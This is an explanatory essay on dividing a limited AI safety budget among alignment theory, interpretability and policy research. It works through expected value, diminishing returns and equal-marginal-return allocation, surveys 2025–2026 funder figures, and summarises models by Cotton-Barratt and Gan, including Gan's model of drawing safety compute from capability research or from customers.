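# Dividing a limited research budget among uncertain strategies for reducing AI risk

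## What is being divided, and among what

Reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence takes money, researchers' time and computing power, all of which are limited. Funders and people working in the field have to divide these resources among strategies without yet knowing which ones will matter.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and three strategies to choose from. The sum is realistic. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that the online grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, reports that Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, and the Astralis Foundation in Britain each planned to give about that much in 2026.

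The funder could pay for alignment theory, which looks for mathematical arguments that an AI system will pursue the aims its designers intended, even once people can no longer check its work. Such arguments may not exist, or may apply only to systems far simpler than the ones companies build. Interpretability research examines a trained model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. Researchers might learn to spot a model with dangerous aims before anyone deploys it, or they might only come to understand parts of the model that pose no danger. Policy research works out rules for AI developers, such as mandatory testing, and how a government could enforce them. A good proposal does little unless a government adopts it, and governments are hard to predict. Leicht calls US policy erratic in *The Flood*, an essay on money in American AI politics, and describes executive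 orders that officials announce, delay, invert and then ignore.

### The basic terms, with small numbers

Each of these strategies uses resources now and may or may not reduce AI risk later. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that spending $10 million on alignment theory has a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here, the expected reduction is (1/20 × 1) + (19/20 × 0) = 0.05 percentage points.

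The actual result will be a reduction of one point or nothing, and the expected value of 0.05 points only puts bets with different odds on the same scale. A policy proposal with a 1 in 4 chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points has the same expected value, though it is five times as likely to succeed. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, explained its early interest in AI along these lines to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said the probability looked low, but the outcome would be large enough to justify the attention.

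Now suppose the first $10 million for interpretability has an expected value of 0.10 points, the second $10 million adds 0.06 and the third would add 0.02. Returns are diminishing, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, because a sensible funder pays for the best people and ideas first. After $20 million, the average return is 0.08 points per $10 million, but the marginal return, meaning what the next $10 million would add, is only 0.02. That $10 million would add 0.05 if spent on theory, which is two and a half times as much. A funder who compared theory's 0.05 with interpretability's average of 0.08 would keep funding interpretability by mistake, because the average describes money already spent.

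Global health offers a real example of this, measured in children's lives saved. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article on the expected boom in giving, reports that the marginal cost of saving a child's life may rise in the coming years from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Charities buy the cheapest options first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines, so additional money goes to more expensive ones. Berger regards the rise as good news because it would mean that donors had already funded the cheaper ways of saving lives.

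AI safety has no such unit. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient funds, says that grantmakers in the field seldom estimate cost-effectiveness in numbers. They rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the outcomes of similar grants. Coefficient has a numerical bar for its global health grants but does not apply it to AI safety. So the declining series above (0.10, 0.06, 0.02) illustrates a fall in returns that funders believe in but nobody has measured. Returns could also become negative. Leicht argues that political money mobilises opponents when it flows too narrowly and visibly, and could discredit the whole issue, in which case the marginal dollar does harm. His argument concerns campaigns and advocacy more than research, but the two often share organisations and donors.

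A portfolio divides a whole budget among bets, such as $50 million for theory, $30 million for interpretability and $20 million for policy. Concentration means putting everything into one bet. Both terms also apply to a whole community, whose spending can be spread out even when one funder's is concentrated. If our funder gives all $100 million to policy research, its own budget is fully concentrated, but the field's overall allocation shifts by only about five percentage points, since donations to the field are expected to total about $1.9 billion in 2026.

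### Money, time and computing power

Money can be divided into grants of almost any size. By 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's figures, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, had given out 1,181 of its smallest awards, averaging just under $3,000. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new alignment research organisation, Resolution. But small grants use up grantmakers' attention, because somebody has to judge each one. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that staff time is also the main limit on its impact.

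A researcher's time can't be divided nearly as finely as money. Someone who splits the week between theory and interpretability has to keep up with two literatures and may not reach the frontier of either. Researchers also can't easily replace one another, since a policy analyst can't take over a proof. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist in mathematics, is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it aims to hire 10 to 30 people by January and 30 to 100 for September 2027. Coefficient approved the institute's first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, but hiring the people will take a year, if they come. Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, our funder can quickly raise theory's share of the budget without changing the share of researchers who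 work on it.

AI companies hold most of the computing power that advanced AI research needs. Outsiders rent it or receive it as a gift with conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on the company's own service, for safety work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Manifund reports that Nvidia, the chip maker, promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Observer reports that the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had donated computing power worth $108.3 million by mid-May, but for scientific and AI research in general. None of this can pay a policy analyst's salary. Interpretability research can use a lot of computing power and theory usually uses much less, so a portfolio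 that divides money evenly may divide computing power very unevenly. A researcher who wants to study the inner workings of a company's unreleased model also needs that company's permission, whatever the size of the grant.

### Who decides, and how much they spend

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism count cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. By late 2026, some single grants were many times that size. Manifund's bulletin has the fullest recent list of funders. It covers only donations, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and what governments spend on their own institutes.

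| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 2025: published grants of two funds; 2026: its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of AI safety grantees |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 2026: an aim from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
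| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 2026: an upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A target from a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 2026: main round only; most grants concern AI |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | Some money appears in two rows |

The totals simply add up the rows, so any errors in the rows carry over. By these totals, Coefficient's share of giving was 72% in 2025 and would be 54% in 2026. That fall depends heavily on uncertain 2026 figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million that it said in June it was finalising, and Longview only repeats its 2025 total, Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 63%. 80,000 Hours, citing an earlier estimate, puts the share through 2024 at well over half. It is safe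 to conclude that Coefficient accounts for more than half of the philanthropic money, and has for years.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India, that money flows largely through their foundation, Good Ventures, which gives on Coefficient's recommendation. Coefficient says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, from malaria to farm animals, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures.

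That "more than $1 billion" is different from the over $1 billion that Coefficient says it is on track to commit in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Coefficient says it committed $168 million to these areas in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The $351 million is smaller than Manifund's $409 million partly because Manifund includes a fund for global catastrophic risks. Manifund also warns that the public database misses some large grants, including the one to Resolution. Commitments are promises that often cover several years. The $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and the more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two. When commitments grow this fast, they far exceed what researchers spend in the same year.

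The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and uses a different method, the S-process. Evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and the fund bases its grants on those valuations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been its only funder. In the main round of 2026, he contributed $34.10 million and Moskovitz joined him with $29.03 million. A list of thirteen funders therefore overstates the number of independent sources of money, though the fund's evaluators may well choose differently from Coefficient's staff.

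The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and it could eventually outspend everyone else on the list. For now it has three publicly named people working on what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety, biological defence and cyber defence. It offers no way to apply for AI safety money. Berger told Smith that the foundation and Coefficient overlap considerably in the areas they choose and try to share notes.

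Governments control modest research budgets and, more importantly, set the rules. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, said that on 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office would become the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced AI. The American and British institutes test models before release, but only with the companies' consent. All of these bodies are small teams. Philanthropists cannot buy binding powers, which is one reason to fund policy research. Berger argues that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate and to hire experts.

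The AI companies control the models, most of the computing power and the working hours of many of the field's researchers. Their charitable budgets are a poor guide to how much they spend on safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows in non-profits, according to TNW, but the first sum pays for uses of its Claude models in health and farming. Shareholders may give more now that Anthropic has listed on the stock market. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

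Estimates of total AI safety funding to date vary with the purpose of whoever is counting. In November 2026, Manifund's Trace database listed $3.5 billion, with grants going back to 2007. 80,000 Hours guesses that the total was under $5 billion by the middle of that year. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who maps its organisations and donors, had earlier put funding from a small group of donors at more than $1 billion. The group included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Her figure is lower than the field's own later ones, so the dispute is less about the amount than about whether so few donors should have so much influence.

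The funder with $100 million thus enters a field where one organisation gives more than half the money, a few companies hold the computing power and a small number of people can do the research. What share of total spending, including everyone else's, should each of the three bets receive? What should one person do with a single career and perhaps a few thousand dollars to give? And should these decisions be made by one large funder, several that may disagree, or the researchers themselves?

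## Expected value and the proportions it implies

The funder with $100 million can look for the best division by moving one dollar at a time. If the last dollar it gave to alignment theory bought less expected risk reduction than one more dollar would buy in interpretability, it should move that dollar to interpretability, and repeat this process until no such move is left. The last dollar in every funded bet then has the same expected return, and the first dollar in any unfunded bet would return less. This is the equal-marginal-return rule, and two bets can satisfy it while receiving very different sums.

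The procedure depends on diminishing returns, which let the funder rank every possible dollar of spending from best to worst and spend in that order until the money runs out. *The Optimal Allocation of Resources Among Heterogeneous Individuals* (Wang, 2020) derives such a ranking for a planner who divides resources among many people. The ranking doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a planner whose budget doubles only goes further down the same list.

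Calculating budget shares from the rule requires two facts about each bet. The first is its weight, w, which is the probability that the approach works multiplied by its value if it does. The second is its return curve, which is how the results grow with the money spent. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that alignment theory has a 5% chance of being worth 10 units of risk reduction, interpretability a 30% chance of being worth 1 unit, and policy research a 40% chance of being worth half a unit. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so theory has the largest weight although it is the least likely to work. Assume for now that the probabilities are right and that the bets do not overlap, so success in one does not reduce the value of another.

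### Three return curves

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the money spent on a bet adds the same amount to its expected result. The expected result of spending x is w × log(x), and the marginal return is w/x. The rule requires w/x to be the same for every bet, so x must be proportional to w. The funder therefore spends $50 million on theory, $30 million on interpretability and $20 million on policy, since 0.5/50, 0.3/30 and 0.2/20 all equal 0.01.

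If results instead grow in proportion to x^a, where a is between 0 and 1, the marginal return is a × w × x^(a−1). Setting it equal across the bets makes x proportional to w^(1/(1−a)). At a = 0.5, doubling the result takes four times the money, and the exponent on w is 2. The squared weights are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so theory gets 66% of the budget, interpretability 24% and policy 11% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). At a = 0.9, the exponent is 10. Since 0.5^10 is about 165 times as large as 0.3^10, theory gets 99% and interpretability 1%, with almost nothing for policy.

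In the limiting case, a = 1, returns are constant. The marginal return to each strategy is then its weight w, however much the funder has already spent on it, so moving a dollar to theory from a strategy with a lower weight always helps, and the whole budget goes to theory. This would still be true if theory's weight were 0.34 and the other two were 0.33 each.

| Results grow with | Shares are proportional to | Theory / interpretability / policy, % |
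|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of x | w | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Square root of x | w squared | 66 / 24 / 11 |
| x to the power 0.9 | w to the power 10 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| x itself (constant returns) | no proportion: the largest w takes all | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Giving each bet a share equal to its weight is therefore right only if returns are logarithmic. Dividing the money in proportion to each bet's probability of success also assumes that all the bets would be equally valuable if they worked, which is not true in the example. Probabilities of 5%, 30% and 40% would give theory about 7% of the money, when it should get half under logarithmic returns and more under any other curve in the table.

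If returns follow the square root, a funder who splits the money 50/30/20 achieves as much as a perfectly divided $97 million would, so the split wastes about $3 million. If a = 0.9, the same split wastes about $18 million. Putting everything on theory when returns follow the square root wastes about $34 million. With these weights, a funder who can't tell which curve applies therefore risks wasting more by concentrating than by spreading, though the margin depends on how unequal the weights are.

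Funders use such curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in 2021 that it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve equivalent to a = 0.625. With the weights above, that curve would give a split of about 74/19/6. The same funder later wrote that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, perhaps partly because this makes the mathematics convenient. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, publishes the shares that its Cross-Cause Fund recommends, based on a model, for dividing marginal donations among funds in three cause areas. Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, so the choice between 50/30/20 and 66/24/11 depends on an argument about how research works.

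Proportional shares also appear when the effects of bets multiply instead of adding up, so that good research achieves little without good policy, and vice versa. *When causes multiply* derives that money should then be divided in proportion to each cause's output elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the overall result grows when spending on that cause grows by 1%. The mathematics is the same as before because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

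With a purely logarithmic curve, the marginal return w/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so every bet gets some money, however poor it is. A more sensible curve starts at a finite slope, such as w × log(1 + x/50) with x in millions of dollars. The same $100 million then splits 75/25/0, and policy gets nothing. Using this curve is equivalent to assuming that each bet had received $50 million before the funder gave anything.

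### Money already spent

In practice, earlier donors have always spent something. Suppose they have spent $70 million on theory, $20 million on interpretability and $10 million on policy. Under logarithmic returns, the next million dollars would add about 0.007 units in theory (0.5/70), 0.015 in interpretability (0.3/20) and 0.02 in policy (0.2/10). The next dollar should therefore go to policy, even though it has the lowest weight.

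Policy remains the best use of new money for only about the first $3 million. After that, funding for policy and interpretability should grow together, and theory should receive nothing until donors have added a total of $40 million. The totals are then $70 million, $42 million and $28 million, which restores the 50/30/20 split. So a new funder with $40 million who believes that theory is the most promising strategy and that returns are logarithmic should give theory nothing.

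Other curves give different answers for the same spending history. Under square-root returns, the next dollar achieves the most in interpretability. At a = 0.9, it achieves the most in theory research, where returns have hardly fallen despite the $70 million already spent. Two funders can therefore agree on every weight and on past spending but still disagree about the next grant because they assume different curves.

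*Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives the example of an investor, Alice, who manages $1 million of a combined portfolio. She would like the whole portfolio to hold mostly stocks, but the nine other managers plan to buy only stocks, so she does best by putting her entire million into bonds. An observer could infer little from that purchase about which asset she prefers, just as an outsider can't infer a funder's opinion of theory from the size of its latest theory grants.

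The relevant total also includes money that others will spend later, before the problem has to be solved. Donors who expect interpretability to attract plenty of money next year should already treat it as crowded. Past spending counts only to the extent that it paid for work a new grant would otherwise have to fund. If most of the $70 million went into a line of theory that has since failed, the next dollar in theory is worth more than 0.5/70, unless the failure also lowered the probability of success and with it the weight. A few thousand dollars are too little to change any of these marginal returns, so a small donor can give the whole amount to whichever bet has the highest one.

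### Thresholds and fixed costs

The first dollar in a bet is often worth nothing, though the analysis so far has assumed it is worth the most. An experiment may need a whole cluster of chips to run at all, and a half-funded research team may spend its year on fundraising.

Suppose each of the three bets needs $20 million before it produces anything, and that results then grow with the square root of any spending above that amount. A funder with $50 million who spreads it evenly gives each bet just under $17 million and achieves nothing. It should put all $50 million into theory. Funding theory alone remains the best plan until the budget reaches about $96 million, when adding interpretability becomes worthwhile. At that point theory's grant falls from $96 million to $61 million, and interpretability's rises from nothing to $35 million. Policy gets nothing until the budget reaches $230 million.

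Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007) studied projects whose marginal returns first rise and then fall. They consider this shape particularly common when the output is a probability, such as the chance that a research and development project succeeds. They found the same pattern in general form. When the budget is below a lower cutoff, all of it should go to one project. Above that cutoff, a project's share can jump, and can even shrink as the budget grows. The budget must exceed an upper cutoff before further increases give every project more capital.

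Wang's queue breaks down here because money put into a bet returns nothing until the first $20 million has been spent. The equal-marginal-return rule still holds among the bets the funder pays for, but it no longer determines which bets to fund. Splitting $50 million evenly among the three bets satisfies the rule, because the last dollar in each returns zero. To find the right set, the funder has to compare whole plans: theory alone, theory with interpretability, and all three.

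A strategy's funding threshold applies to the total from all donors, not to each donor's contribution. If others have already paid the first $20 million, a new donor's money goes where additional funding has high returns, and small grants make sense again.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

These examples assumed that the funder knows where the threshold lies. In research the funder usually doesn't, and this ignorance restores diminishing returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument about what he calls problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or describing human values concretely.

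Cotton-Barratt starts with an all-or-nothing threshold. People solve a problem of difficulty D completely once they have spent D on it, and achieve nothing until then. They don't know D even to within an order of magnitude. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that they should not assign more than a 30% probability to D lying between X and 10X, for any amount X. Their probability distribution for D then forms a broad, fairly flat hump on a logarithmic scale. He replaces this hump with a uniform distribution on the same scale, running from the lowest plausible difficulty to the highest.

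The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the cost range that lies below z on a log scale, or log(z/lowest) divided by log(highest/lowest). If a problem might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to solve, the range spans four factors of ten, so each factor of ten carries a 25% chance and each doubling about 7.5%. The marginal chance is proportional to 1/z. As seen from the start, the chance that the next million dollars solves the problem is about 1.1% when spending has reached $10 million and 0.11% when it has reached $100 million. A funder who has spent the $100 million without success can rule out the lower half of the log range, which roughly doubles the probability. Each problem of this sort is solved all at once at some unknown level of spending, but the expected returns rise smoothly with the logarithm of spending.

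If the funder's three bets are all of this kind, and their possible difficulties span the same number of orders of magnitude, the equal-marginal-return rule again gives shares proportional to the weights. A wider range of possible difficulty calls for a smaller share, but the correction is mild. A problem whose difficulty might span six orders of magnitude gets half the weight of one that spans three. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt conjectured that someone who knows the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty should work on all of them in parallel, with resources proportional to the benefits. He had no easy way to analyse the idea, but it is another form of the 50/30/20 rule.

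That essay also extends the argument from single problems to whole fields. It assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. There are then about as many problems that cost around $10 million as around $1 million. Solving either group brings about the same total benefit, but the more expensive group costs ten times as much, so benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. This holds for researchers who start with the easiest problems and, roughly, for those who know enough to choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost. It holds less well if they work on everything at once. In a simulation with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4 as total resources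 rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic growth. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

Cotton-Barratt collected some evidence from actual fields in a companion piece. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grows linearly over time while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow the same pattern, though the exhaustion of easy targets may not be the only reason. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square root relation in young ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress, but his theory is consistent with this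 finding, since it allows for returns higher than logarithmic early in a field's life and lower ones late.

AI safety is a young field, so the square root may be the better choice. If so, the most promising strategy should get about two thirds of the money instead of half.

The assumption of logarithmic returns mainly reflects ignorance about a problem, and it should be replaced when something is known about that problem. Cotton-Barratt describes a project with a predictable, repetitive part that requires 1,000 units, so that nothing can be achieved before that point and much may be achieved soon after. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the example of the Covid vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but it was clear that going from $1 million to $2 million would not appreciably help, while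 going from $100 billion to $200 billion would. The essay itself also discusses linear problems, such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard, where each lorry-load costs about the same to remove and a second doubling of spending achieves twice as much as the first.

A more worrying exception for AI safety is a problem with no plan of attack. The essay's example is teleportation, where more research money would be wasted because nobody knows where to begin. One commenter applied this to AI, citing a remark by Rob Bensinger that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the problem. If that is right about alignment theory, its return curve is flat at the start, and the weight of 0.5 applies to a world in which somebody has already had the key idea. Another commenter, who had found no organisation to fund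 while looking into adaptation to extreme heat, pointed out that very neglected fields may have nowhere to put the money.

The flat box also assumes that a solution exists somewhere inside it, which may not be true for alignment theory. That doubt fits naturally in the probability inside w, which should fall after each expensive failure. Failure therefore affects the expected return on the next dollar in two opposing ways. It rules out the easy versions of the problem, which raises the chance that success is near if a solution exists, but it also makes it more likely that no solution exists. The argument for logarithmic returns does not determine which effect is larger.

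### A proposed model for AI safety

Cotton-Barratt applied the 1/z rule to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work aimed at two scenarios, one where human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one where it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either scenario is the probability that it happens, times how relevant today's work would be to it, divided by the total resources the problem will receive before people need the answer.

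The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were that the early scenario is 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late one will receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so an extra dollar for the early scenario would do about three times as much direct good as one for the late scenario. Under the equal-marginal-return rule, the early scenario should get about a third as much money as the late one (0.22 × 1.5), but the researchers expected it to get a tenth as much.

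The result depended on uncertain estimates and on the choice of model. Estimates of relative likelihood ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, and those of relative resources from 1.4 to 30. In a second model, where work today attracts more work tomorrow, the late scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work". Under square-root returns, marginal value falls with the square root of total resources, so the factor of ten shrinks to about 3.2. The first model's result then drops from 3.3 to about 1, which would remove the case for moving money to the early scenario.

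With a grant of $119,670 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, he and his colleagues then set out to build a fuller version. According to the Institute's page on the grant, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the project would model the cost-effectiveness of extra resources across AI safety. The model would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI arrives, what architecture produces it and whether something stronger quickly replaces it. The team planned to take some parameters from existing forecasts and ask experts for others. They would also measure how near-sighted people are about future problems by checking how well past plans for such problems had held up. They meant to use all this to recommend what the AI safety community should fund.

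*AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) described the work a little later. Max Dalton, a colleague, had made a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model suited technical research best, since results there are easier to see, and worked less well for strategy research, whose effect is hard to quantify. Cotton-Barratt had also come to think that the model should separate worlds where one actor gains a decisive advantage from worlds where nobody does. Kumar reports no shares or other numerical results. The difficulty with strategy research is a serious problem for applying such a model to the three bets, because a bet may get a low weight only because its effect is hard to measure.

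### Where the computing power for safety should come from

The most detailed recent use of the rule concerns computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether an AI company should make room for more safety research by serving its customers less or by slowing its capability research, the work that makes its models stronger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, under the author's direction.

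In the model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the top human experts. Danger accumulates with every month the AI spends at a given level of capability and with every step up to a higher level, however slowly the company takes that step. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger by the same proportion. A regulator picks the shares of computing power that minimise the probability of a permanent loss of human control, subject to a cap on the services that customers lose and a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

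Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats the results as consequences of the example's judgments, not as estimates. Using 25% instead changes the level of risk but not the answer about who should pay.

The pace of capability research and the value of customer services both grow with the square root of the computing power they receive. So does half of safety learning, while the other half needs no computing power of its own because it comes from sources such as watching models already in use. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Where nothing else constrains the choice, the best split at any moment gives all three uses the same marginal value, and Gan shows that the shares are then proportional to the squared weights. Weights in the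 ratio 2:1:1, for example, give shares of four sixths, one sixth and one sixth. This is the square-root case from above, except that the weights now change over time. Safety knowledge, for instance, is worth as much as the future danger it can still reduce.

A unit of computing power produces the same direct gain in safety wherever it comes from, so the best source depends on the side effects. Taking it from capability research slows the AI's progress, which gives knowledge longer to build up before each capability level arrives but also exposes the world to each level for longer. Gan's Proposition 1 compares these two effects. With the baseline numbers, the extra time to learn matters more, and a unit taken from capability research reduces cumulative danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, customers would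 be the better source even by this measure.

Slowing down also affects customers, which is the subject of Proposition 2. They wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when it finishes. The effect of the second delay depends on how much of the company's computing power customers can use afterwards. If they can use 95%, delay loses them a lot of service, and taking computing power directly from customers removes more danger per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research (0.084 against 0.062). If their share stays at 45%, delay loses them little, and taking it from capability research removes more (0.111 against 0.084). The two sources are equal at a customer share of 63.5%.

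Under Proposition 3, a regulator who is willing to impose larger losses should at some point take computing power from capability research, because the less customers have left, the more the next unit is worth to them. In the baseline, this happens when the cap on lost services passes about 30%, even if customers could use all the computing power that capability research releases. Under Proposition 4, safety research should have its largest share, relative to customers, early on, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger. This may not hold if safety research becomes much more productive as the AI improves.

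If services to customers may fall by at most 11.5%, diverting resources from them can raise safety's share from 5% to just under 15%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%. If the regulator may also cut capability research, the best plan that Gan tested lowers it by less than one further percentage point. In these results, the timing of safety research matters much more than whether its resources come only from services or also from capability research, at least while the loss of services stays small.

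Whether extra safety work should take computing power from capability research or from customers also depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, the extra should come from there, however much customers can use. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%, because the 73% includes free users and internal use. Anthropic estimates that safety takes about 6% of its research computing power, but it based this estimate on best-effort labels from a single week.

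Gan's regulator, by contrast, can observe every use and enforce every share. The model contains one company, with no aims of its own, and represents its rival only by the 12-month deadline. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, and in the baseline the danger ends when the 18 months of progress are complete. In a test where danger continues afterwards, the risk is far higher but the break-even point barely changes. Gan also tried 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. Committing to fixed shares in advance added almost no risk under most of them, but added several percentage points in cases where safety work also speeds up capabilities.

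The return curve is again the most influential assumption. If the value of customer services grew with computing power to the power 0.25 instead of 0.5, returns would diminish faster, and customers' last units of computing power would be so valuable that the reallocated computing power should come from capability research in every case. At a power of 0.75, it should come from customers in both of the main cases, even if they could use none of the computing power released later. Short-run data on how buyers respond to the price of AI services suggest that returns diminish very fast, which would favour taking the computing power from capability research, but customers may respond differently over longer periods. Gan describes the curve as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

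## Reasons to diversify

So far, the case for splitting a budget has rested on diminishing returns. People who recommend a portfolio often have a different reason, taken from the common advice that savers should never put all their money into one company.

### The argument from finance

That advice assumes that investors dislike variance, a measure of how widely the possible results scatter around their average, and that spreading money over several investments lowers it.

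Suppose every company in a market either doubles in value or goes bankrupt, with equal probability. An investor who puts $100 into one company ends up with $200 or nothing. If she puts $50 into each of two companies whose results are independent, she has a 1 in 4 chance of $200, a 1 in 2 chance of $100 and a 1 in 4 chance of nothing. Her average result is still $100, but the standard deviation falls from $100 to about $71. With 25 independent companies it falls to $20. If the companies always rise and fall together, splitting the money among them doesn't reduce the standard deviation.

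A funder who backs 25 unrelated projects can predict what share of them will succeed more accurately than a funder who backs only one.

The premise that investors dislike variance is harder to apply to research funding. Investors mostly dislike variance because each extra dollar is less useful than the last, so losing $100 hurts more than gaining $100 helps. *Risk aversion*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, distinguishes this from pure risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles in whatever a person ultimately values. Ordinary investors have reason to diversify even without pure risk aversion, because they value money for what it buys.

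A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in AI risk values lowering the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9% exactly as much as lowering it from 3% to 2%. It therefore has no reason to pay extra for a more predictable result. For example, the long-shot theory grant and the likelier policy proposal have the same expected value. The theory grant's result has two and a half times the standard deviation, but funding either one lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.95%.

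The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Slate* in 1997 that small donors should give to only one charity. *Philanthropic diversification*, another entry in the same wiki, makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities because of diminishing returns. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmaking institutions, not to typical individual donors. The funder with $100 million falls under the exception because of its size, not because it dislikes variance.

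Variance can still matter through its effect on the donor. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026) suggests that large donors start with about 70% in well-evidenced giving, 20–30% in funds that take risks and up to 10% in direct long shots. In venture capital, which he uses as a guide, about 4% of financings return more than ten times the money. At that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success. Making fifty grants would reduce this to 13%, but the expected benefit would stay the same if each grant were a tenth of the size and the benefit scaled with the money. A commenter asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the option with the highest expected value. Lewars called that defensible, but said he hadn't wanted to recommend something so extreme without knowing the donor.

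Lewars draws a better reason to diversify from his experience as an adviser. He says failed grants embarrass people, and he thinks most donors would quit within a year if they took the same risks with their giving as with their investments. A spread of grants raises the expected result if it keeps someone giving for a decade. Lewars discloses that he manages a fund that offers such a spread.

### How the bets are related

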